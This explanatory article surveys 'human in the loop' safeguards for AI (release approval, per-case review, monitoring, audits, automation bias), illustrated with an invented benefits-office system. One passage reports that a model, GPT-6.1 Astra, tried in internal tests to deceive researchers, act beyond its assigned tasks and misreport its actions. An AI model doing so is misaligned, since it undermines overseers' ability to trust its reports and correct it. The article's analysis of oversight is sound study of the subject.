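# "Human in the loop" as an AI safeguard: approving the product, deciding each case or reviewing afterwards

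## Where a person can stand when an AI system acts

"Human in the loop" refers to people's role in an automated system. Companies, public bodies and lawmakers use the phrase to describe a safeguard in which a person is involved when an AI system produces a medical reading, a hiring recommendation or a decision about somebody's money, and can keep the system from doing harm. Definitions differ on how much involvement is required. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), covers any system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the phrase as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They chose that narrow definition because most regulators think in those terms, but they consider it misleading because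 people affect such systems in many other ways.

People can oversee an AI system from very different positions. In an invented example, a city benefits office buys an AI system that reads applications for housing support, checks them against the rules and drafts a refusal letter whenever the applicant seems to earn too much. The company that developed and sold the system is the provider. The office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. The system's one flaw is that it treats a single payment of back wages as regular monthly income, so it drafts refusals for some people who qualify.

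The office's director decides whether to put the system into use. This is release approval, in which people decide that an AI product may be used, before it produces any outputs that affect anyone. The provider made a similar decision when it put the product on sale. The director can turn the product down, ask for changes or restrict it to simple claims. If the tests include an applicant with back wages, she can prevent all the faulty refusals. She can't correct individual letters, because nobody has applied yet.

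Steering means that a person forms the decision and uses the AI system as one source, instead of approving a finished proposal. A caseworker, for example, might read the payslips, ask the system what the income limit is or which documents are missing, and then decide. He can change both the result and the reasons for it, but only in his own cases, so his colleagues will still get the wrong income figure.

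In case-by-case review, the system writes each refusal letter in full, and a signing officer must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. The officer can stop a flawed letter but can't prevent the system from repeating the flaw in the next one. She also never sees the applications for which the system drafted no refusal.

Under live monitoring, the system acts by default, but a person watches and can stop or change an output before it takes effect. Here the letters wait in a queue until five o'clock, and a duty supervisor can pull any of them before it goes out. He has the same power over a single letter as the signing officer, if he gets to it in time.

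Finally, an auditor takes a sample of last month's letters. This is after-the-fact review, in which people use audits, samples, complaints, appeals or incident reports to examine outputs that have already taken effect. The auditor is well placed to notice that the wrong refusals all involve back wages. She can have the office reopen those claims and get the system fixed, but the claimants will already have spent a month without the money.

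### Gates and switches

In loose usage, any of these five people is a human in the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose stricter terms, based on cause and effect, that apply only while a system is in operation. To use them, one identifies a decision process, such as the steps from an application to a letter that takes effect, and its default path, which is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. A person's place depends on whether that path can reach an effective decision without them.

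A person is in the loop if the default path cannot produce decisions without them. Baum and Laux call this person a gate, because the process stops until the person contributes something. A person is on the loop if the default path produces decisions unaided but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. The caseworker and the signing officer are gates, and the duty supervisor is a switch.

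The dividing line falls between levels 5 and 6 of a scale that the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, in the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale this is one more small increment of automation, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. For example, if the responsible person is off sick for a day, a level 5 system leaves the refusals unsent and applicants waiting, while a level 6 system sends every refusal, including the wrong ones.

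The classification does not depend on how carefully anyone works. If a letter needs a signature before it goes out, whoever signs is a gate, even if she signs four hundred a day without reading them. When the duty supervisor looks at a letter and lets it go, he has not changed what happens to it, although his attention still matters because he would have stopped a faulty one. When he pulls a letter, his action is necessary to what happens next, so for that letter he is in the same position as a gate. A veto and a refusal to approve can therefore look identical to an observer, but a letter that nobody acts on goes out if the supervisor only has a veto and is held if it needs approval.

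A person's position also depends on what one counts as part of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The same driver is a gate for the lane changes, a switch for the route, and has no real-time role in the braking. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary?* (2024) makes the same point about weapons, noting that a loop has a human in it if it is wide enough to include the pilot's decision to release the weapon, but may not if it is narrower. The benefits office could likewise draw the process widely and claim that its director is in the loop for every letter, since there would be no letters without her signature. Baum and Laux's limit to the operating period rules out that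 claim, because the director helped bring the system into existence but does nothing on the path from any particular application to its refusal.

The distinction between gate and switch does not separate steering from case-by-case review, since the person is necessary in both. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) comes closer by distinguishing "a single endpoint action" from "involved interaction". Baum and Laux address the problem by also asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not, because the system supplies part of what the surgeon perceives. They treat this as a matter of degree. The caseworker with the payslips is in nearly the same position as the judge, and a signing officer who sees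 only the system's summary of the file is somewhat closer to the surgeon's position.

### Changing one letter or changing the process

Baum and Laux further divide the people on the loop by when they act. Synchronous oversight happens while the system runs, early enough to affect the output. Review is still synchronous even if the office holds a whole week's letters until someone has checked the batch, because no letter takes effect before then. Asynchronous oversight comes later, through daily logs or weekly audits, and leads to new settings or retraining. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits on the system beforehand, such as barring it from drafting any refusal where the payslips show an irregular payment, and then does not watch the individual cases. The car's emergency braking allows anticipatory oversight because someone can adjust its sensitivity in advance, even though no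 one can step in at the moment of braking.

Only synchronous oversight can change a given output before it takes effect. Asynchronous and anticipatory oversight change the process that produces future outputs. A person reviewing a single letter judges whether that decision was acceptable, while a person setting a limit in advance judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough. An appeal fits this scheme awkwardly because it comes after the event but concerns one decision. It can reverse an applicant's refusal, but may leave the process unchanged.

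Anticipatory oversight can be hard to tell apart from design, because every design choice limits what a system will later do and any designer might therefore claim to be an overseer. Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish them. The person must act on a live decision process during the product's operational life, which runs from the provider's first deployment until the product is withdrawn. The limits must suit a particular setting, such as one benefit in one office, rather than the system's behaviour in general. Most important to them, the person must be able to observe the system's behaviour and revise the limits. They class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design, not oversight. This follows from the definition of a switch, because a person who can no longer intervene cannot correct anything.

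If the director approves the product's release once and has no further say, her approval counts as part of the system's design, however carefully she made it. If she approves the system for six months, for simple claims only, and then examines the refusals and can tighten the limits or withdraw the product, she has a continuing role that could qualify as anticipatory oversight. This distinction doesn't determine how much harm a single decision prevents, since rejecting a product prevents all the wrong letters it would have sent.

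| Arrangement | Place in Baum and Laux's scheme | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release approval, given once | Design, outside the scheme | The office never uses the system |
| Release approval with power to revise | On the loop, anticipatory | After approval, the system runs within the existing limits |
| Steering | In the loop (gate) | The application stays undecided |
| Case-by-case review | In the loop (gate) | The draft stays unsent |
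| Live monitoring | On the loop (switch), synchronous | The letter goes out |
| After-the-fact review | On the loop, asynchronous | The letter stands, and later ones have the same flaw |

### How the phrase spread

"Human in the loop" originally described a person as one component of an engineer's control loop, with no implication that the person was there to protect anyone. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical documents and found the first distinct printed use of the phrase in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. The early work concerned missile fire control. Birmingham and Taylor (1954) wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". People adapt, which helps when a system is poorly designed but makes their behaviour hard to put into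 an equation. Engineers did sometimes have a person monitor the machine for safety, but Birmingham and Taylor treated that as separate from the operator's function in the loop.

By the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues were describing supervisory control, in which a remote machine makes its own decisions for short periods while a person monitors it and occasionally operates or reprogrammes it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that this is a real loop, because information travels from the sensors to the controller and instructions travel back to the machinery. They find no such return path in systems that make decisions about people. They also note that colleagues who keep each other "in the loop" are only sharing information, normally without expecting anyone to act. In that everyday sense, a person who is copied in on every refusal is in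 the loop, but can still have no control over the decisions.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It quoted the US Air Force, which already expected people to move from "in" to "on" the loop. Two days after the report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive with its own names for similar categories, including "semi-autonomous" and "human-supervised autonomous". The directive required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) objected that nobody could tell what level was appropriate, and asked whether one operator in charge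 of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard.

By 1993, Anderson and Fort found, machine learning researchers were also using the phrase for people who train an algorithm. In this sense, an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about is a human in the loop, though she may have no contact with any decision the finished system makes. Around the same time, some writers began to use the phrase for any human involvement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see the separate uses of the phrase combined in today's AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons. The user's responses may also be used to train the next model.

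"Human in the loop" has become a general reassurance. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) described technology leaders who answer fears about lost jobs, errors and even the destruction of society by saying that there will always be humans in the loop. The article found that the phrase could refer to a person who prompts a chatbot, takes over from an agent to type in payment details, or checks the finished work. It added that people also label the training data and score a model's answers. In the benefits office, the people doing this labelling and scoring would include workers who know nothing about the city.

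### Automation bias and nominal oversight

A person may hold any of these positions and still fail to use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. The signing officer shows it if she sees a tidy letter with an income figure and signs without opening the payslips. The duty supervisor shows it if he opens only the letters the system has flagged as doubtful, and so never opens the back-wages letter, which has no flag. Agreement alone is not evidence of bias, since an officer may check the payslips before she signs.

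In discussing automatic defences against incoming rockets and shells, Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who wrote that the operator of one such system has only a veto and about half a second to use it, and that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. A longer window would remove the time pressure but might not reduce this deference to the machine, known as automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect among users of AI agents, "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

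Oversight is nominal where a person is formally present but has little chance of noticing or preventing a bad outcome. It is meaningful where people can notice a bad outcome, have the power and time to prevent or repair it, and do so often enough to lower the risk. Baum and Laux similarly require a human overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, with the aim of substantially reducing the risks. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define without an agreed measure of "safe enough". They also hold that an overseer, in that role, stands on the loop. The signing officer's signature makes her part of the process that produces refusals, so she oversees that process only if she also has a second, corrective role.

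Human Rights Watch applied much the same idea to weapons. It counted some that technically had a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. Wilson and colleagues call the use of loop language to make such systems look good "humanwashing". Oversight can be nominal at every desk in the benefits office. The director may sign off on test results she has no means of questioning, the duty supervisor may have nine hundred letters to look through before five o'clock, and the auditor may write an accurate report about back wages for managers who have no budget to change the software.

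## The case for approving the product before release

Release approval suits software because one fault can cause the same error many times. The benefits office's AI system misreads back wages the same way every time they appear. Suppose it drafts 50,000 refusals a year and 1,000 of them are wrong for this reason. A signing officer who catches 80% of the faulty letters finds the same mistake 800 times and still lets 200 wrong refusals through. If the director learns of the fault before launch, she can prevent all 1,000 with a single decision to reject the product or send it back for repair.

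This comparison holds only if she learns of the fault. If testing has an 80% chance of exposing it, release approval also leaves 200 wrong refusals a year on average, although in practice the office would get either none or the full 1,000. The case for release approval is that testers should be more likely than the signing officer to catch the fault, because they work under better conditions. A test team can make up a few hundred applicants with irregular pay, run them through the system overnight and compare the drafts with answers that a benefits lawyer worked out beforehand. The team can then sort the errors by type of income, which would expose a pattern that is hard to see one letter at a time. The signing officer has only the letter in front of her, with no answer key and more letters waiting. The office also pays for the testing once, however many letters it later sends, so it can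 justify spending weeks on it.

Front-line reviewers have little control over the causes of the errors they see. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the harm typically comes from the system's design and the political goals behind its adoption. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green holds him and the companies responsible for putting it into use.

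Some objections to a product have nothing to do with its error rate. A facial recognition system that never made a mistake would still expand surveillance, and an officer who checks each match for accuracy cannot act on that objection. A city council with a vote on whether the police may use the system can reject it for that reason.

### Premarket review of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may sell an AI medical device, though some lower-risk types are exempt. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* names three routes to market: 510(k) clearance, for a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale; de novo authorisation, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the devices with the highest risk. On each route, the manufacturer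 states what the device is for, then gathers and submits evidence that it suits that use. FDA staff, rather than the company, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and they can ask for more or refuse the application.

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before it makes a significant change to a device. This is awkward for AI developers, who often want to retrain a model as new data comes in. The agency's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which lets it authorise later modifications as part of the first marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

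According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. A hypothetical example is software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, which its maker expects to retrain on images from a new model of scanner. The plan would specify which scans the maker will hold back for testing, how many strokes the retrained version must find and how many false alarms it may raise. It would also consider what happens to patients if the update does worse on older scanners. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can run those tests and release a version that passes. It doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers, as the law firm Ballard Spahr points out. If the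 maker wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the agency.

With a plan of this kind, the FDA approves a range of future versions that its staff have not seen. The agency independently reviews the tests and pass marks for updates in advance, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether each update has passed.

### A frontier developer's release decision

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decides for itself whether to release its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

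OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so the results approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group considers whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that these protections work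 and the risk that remains.

The advisory group can then recommend release, request more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, but it can't block a launch. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's input. The board of directors can reverse that decision. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns.

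If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the restrictions begin during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further work until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached this threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said then that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. It still applied the framework when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient.

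Later that month OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and tried to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting the actions it had taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. This is a good case for release approval, because a user who approves an agent's actions one at a time often relies on the agent's own account of what it has done, and an unreliable account makes that check weaker.

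Testing before release can also lead a developer to fix a problem. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with the separate filters around the model switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first had access.

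### Green's two-stage proposal

Green proposes that a public agency openly justify using an algorithm, and that people outside the agency decide whether to approve it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report making the case for the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on the task in question, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The standard of proof rises with the stakes.

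If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. In mixed cases, Green's default is for a person to decide, using the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows it helps.

The report must also give evidence that the planned human oversight works. None of the 41 oversight policies that Green surveyed required such evidence. Green suggests gathering it through laboratory experiments, first with lay people, because those experiments are quick to run, and then with the practitioners who would use the tool. The benefits office could give its signing officers a batch of drafts, some containing the back-wages error, and count how many of the faulty ones they stop. If most of the faulty letters get through, the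 office can't present the signature as a safeguard. Green would assume that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise, and would also require a plan for monitoring it after adoption, for example by tracking when staff override the algorithm.

In the second stage the agency publishes the report, and it can't use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants surveillance technology must first give the City Council a public report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance. The council discusses the proposal at an open meeting and then approves or rejects it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and justifies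 its final rule in light of them. Courts often review whether the agency responded to those comments.

A company's internal sign-off can involve as much technical work, but it gives outsiders much less power. Cambridge's councillors don't work for the department that wants the technology, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers to the executive who decides on the launch. OpenAI's board provides a further check, though it is also part of the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the terms of OpenAI's restructuring require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions.

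Green's proposal also lets people read the safety evidence before release, while they can still refuse. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which sets out its safety evaluations, on the day of the launch, so the public could read the evidence only after the company had made its decision. OpenAI also allows itself to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

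Developers have been bringing in more outside reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the change log of the company's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These arrangements make the evidence more independent, but being able to criticise a risk report doesn't give a reviewer the power to stop a release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to conduct evaluations before deployment.

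### Conditions on the approval

Even a careful approval covers only a defined use, because testers have to know what counts as a failure. Unlike a medical device, a general-purpose model has no defined use, so OpenAI organises its framework around particular catastrophes. The company tests for lesser problems too, but the benefits office can learn almost nothing from its release decision about how the model handles back wages. If the office builds its letter-writing system on such a model, somebody still has to approve that system for housing claims.

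The tests must also resemble actual use, which is why Green wants experiments with practitioners as well as lay people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. But OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to make the model do more.

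Approval lapses when something important changes. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if a change in how people can use a model, such as letting them retrain or download it, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A change control plan lets a device manufacturer skip a repeat application only for changes the FDA has already considered. A new income rule or an extension from simple claims to complicated ones would be reason enough for the benefits office to test again.

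These conditions leave open whether anyone should check the individual letters. Green comes closest to dropping this check when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the decisions worse. OpenAI, by contrast, lists human approval of an AI agent's actions among the safeguards that can support a release, so its approval of a product may assume that people will keep reviewing what the product does. The bolder claim, and the one that needs testing, is that approval of a product for a defined use, by competent people with the power to refuse, can replace review of its outputs.

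## The case for a person deciding each case

Before release, the benefits office can test only the kinds of application that somebody thinks to include. Defenders of individual decisions focus instead on the applicant, and argue that a person should consider her case before a refusal takes effect. They appeal to her circumstances, her dignity, the need for somebody to be responsible, and the risk of irreversible harm, though these arguments don't all support the same arrangement.

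### Facts the system never had

Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. This is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust the estimate or change the treatment. Ordinary accuracy tests may not expose any problem, because the system has not malfunctioned. Similarly, the benefits office might receive an application from a woman whose payslips show a good salary, but whose former partner controls the account it is paid into. The system reads her payslips correctly and drafts a refusal.

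The provider could add a question about access to bank accounts, and another for each new problem that comes to light. Defenders reply that nobody can list every relevant circumstance in advance, and that a person can recognise one the first time it comes up. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, likewise sees a conflict between the law's commitment to individualised justice and courts' use of algorithms that draw on patterns in whole populations.

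This objection to generalising applies more to a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend than to a check of one applicant's payslips against an income limit. Crootof and colleagues point out that an official who makes an exception for everybody gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike, and may add errors to a system that was performing well. The argument for individual treatment also works only if the official can learn the missing facts. A signing officer who sees only the system's summary has no information about the woman's bank account that the system lacked.

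### A decision from someone who can listen

Some defenders would want a person to decide even if the machine never made a mistake. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka argues that people facing decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment are owed "recognition respect", the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents. To show it, someone must appreciate what the decision means for this person's life, endorse the decision as their own judgement and communicate it. She argues that an AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and that an official who merely reports its output does not do it either. She limits the claim to high-stakes decisions and concentrates on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and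 patient.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to an ethics of AI that aims only to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he observes that people value trial by their peers even if a legal expert would reach better verdicts. He thinks one human judging another can show a reciprocity that a machine's verdict might lack. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, connects this reciprocity to democracy, arguing that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, as a judge is and a sentencing program could not be.

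Susienka also worries that caseworkers may stop asking whether the income limit is fair if their office hands refusals to a machine. Having to refuse people face to face gives them a reason to keep asking.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. In the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because they can listen to the applicant, give reasons and let her contest the result. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that a person must make the initial decision, because a prompt appeal to a human official might provide the same hearing. Susienka's argument is closer to the strong version, and counting errors could not confirm or refute it.

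Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman, which found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their view depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third party. A decision can also look more legitimate because a person delivers it, even if that person's explanation is wrong.

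In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) rejects the case for such a right as it stands in European data protection law. He considers its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants the law to support human agency in other ways, either alongside a person in the loop or instead of one. Susienka herself accepts that somebody who has suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and does not want to rule that out.

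### Someone who understood and could have acted

A person who decides a case can also answer for the result, but only if they had some control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough, because the person's task might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their account, which they developed for autonomous weapons and extended to systems such as self-driving cars, sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

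The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A record of correct answers doesn't prove that a system meets this condition, because the condition concerns what the system would do if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that had apparently learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The housing system fails in the same way because it responds to any large payment that month, which usually but not always reflects regular income.

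Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must trace back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A weapon can fail this condition even if nobody means any harm. Its programmers may know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for how they use it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is. Similarly, the housing system's engineers might know that it misreads irregular pay and expect the office to catch the errors, while the director accepts responsibility for the letters but has never heard of the problem.

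Both conditions could hold if the director limited the system to applicants with one steady salary and sent everyone else to a caseworker. She would not have to sign each letter, but she would have to know that the system responds to the right facts in those simple cases, understand where it fails, and accept that she answers for what it sends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of control in principle. They reject the view, which they attribute to Peter Asaro and others in the weapons debate, that control always requires an operator to decide shortly before each attack. But they doubt that military commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to do without that decision.

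The argument from responsibility therefore supports having somebody who understands the system, though that person need not be the one who signs the letter. An officer who signs a refusal without ever having learned how the system calculates income doesn't meet the tracing condition. Besides identifying someone to blame, the condition requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. But control does not guarantee good conduct, because a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions.

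### Errors that nobody can undo

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues describe it, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. The state eventually reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, but refunds can't undo harms such as the loss of a home.

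After a class-action lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The evidence for that remedy is limited. Even when a person had reviewed the allegation, 44% of the findings were wrong, which is poor protection. That error rate was less than half the rate for fully automated cases, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Live monitoring can also stop an error before it takes effect, but the harmful action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas required approval blocks it until someone approves it. Blocking is the better default when the action is irreversible and delay does little harm. A car's emergency brakes, however, should act without waiting for approval, and a family facing eviction next week may lose its home while its application waits for a signature.

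### Nine jobs for one person

These arguments depend on the person in the loop doing different things. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a human in the loop, and note that one person often has several of them at once.

| Job | What it could mean for the signing officer |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting | Fix a wrong income figure, allow for unusual circumstances or counteract a bias against one group |
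| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down |
| Justifying | Give the applicant reasons that she can accept or contest |
| Protecting dignity | Treat the applicant as a person and hear her side |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Standing in | Show that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
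| Interface | Enter the applicant's details or explain the result to her |

Someone can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. An officer who corrects income figures from the files without speaking to applicants may be excellent at catching errors but do nothing for the applicants' dignity. A colleague who phones each applicant to explain the calculation may justify the decisions well but have no power to change them. Crootof and colleagues observe that correcting an error requires the power to change the decision, whereas justifying a decision requires insight into how the machine reached it but not that power. Their example of someone without the power is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do".

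Friction requires even less skill. If regulators made a person approve every high-frequency trade, trading would slow down even if that person never spotted a bad one. The warm-body job exists for the worker's benefit, though professions often defend it by claiming that they catch errors. Having doctors present might protect their jobs without protecting patients, so Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which job they intend the person to do. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding. The number of faulty letters an officer stops is a fair measure of correction, but a poor measure of whether the applicants got a hearing.

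### Forming the decision instead of approving it

Many defenders want the person to do more than approve or reject a finished proposal. Susienka considers a compromise in which the AI system produces a result and a human expert can override it. She doubts that this protects the people affected, because psychological and institutional pressure would make overrides rare and the official would still be distant from the person whose life is at stake. Experiments on reviewers are relevant to the first worry, but the second would remain even if reviewers caught every error.

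The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position in September 2026, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wanted the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

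Steering makes an independent view easier to reach. A caseworker who reads the payslips and talks to the applicant before consulting the system has to work out whether she qualifies. An officer who starts from a finished refusal letter only has to decide whether anything in it is wrong. The letter gives an income figure and a reason, but doesn't mention the former partner who controls the bank account. Baum and Laux argue that the value of human involvement as an independent check often depends on whether the person forms a judgement separately from the system or through it.

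But over time, steering a system can turn into approving its answers. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court described COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as "merely one tool" for a sentencing judge, who could rely on parts of its assessment and reject others. Susienka writes that COMPAS was never meant to be used on its own, but often has been. The caseworker could likewise start asking the system for its answer first and then looking in the payslips for confirmation.

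### When there are too many cases

The obvious objection is cost. If a caseworker needs 45 minutes to consider an application properly, the 50,000 refusals that the housing system drafts each year would take 37,500 hours, or about 23 full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. If a signing officer spends two minutes on each letter, one person is enough. Most of the savings from automation therefore come from removing the attention that defenders of case-by-case decisions value. AI agents can make the problem worse. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may be too fast, too opaque and too numerous in their actions for people to monitor or review each one effectively, but that limits set in advance could still work.

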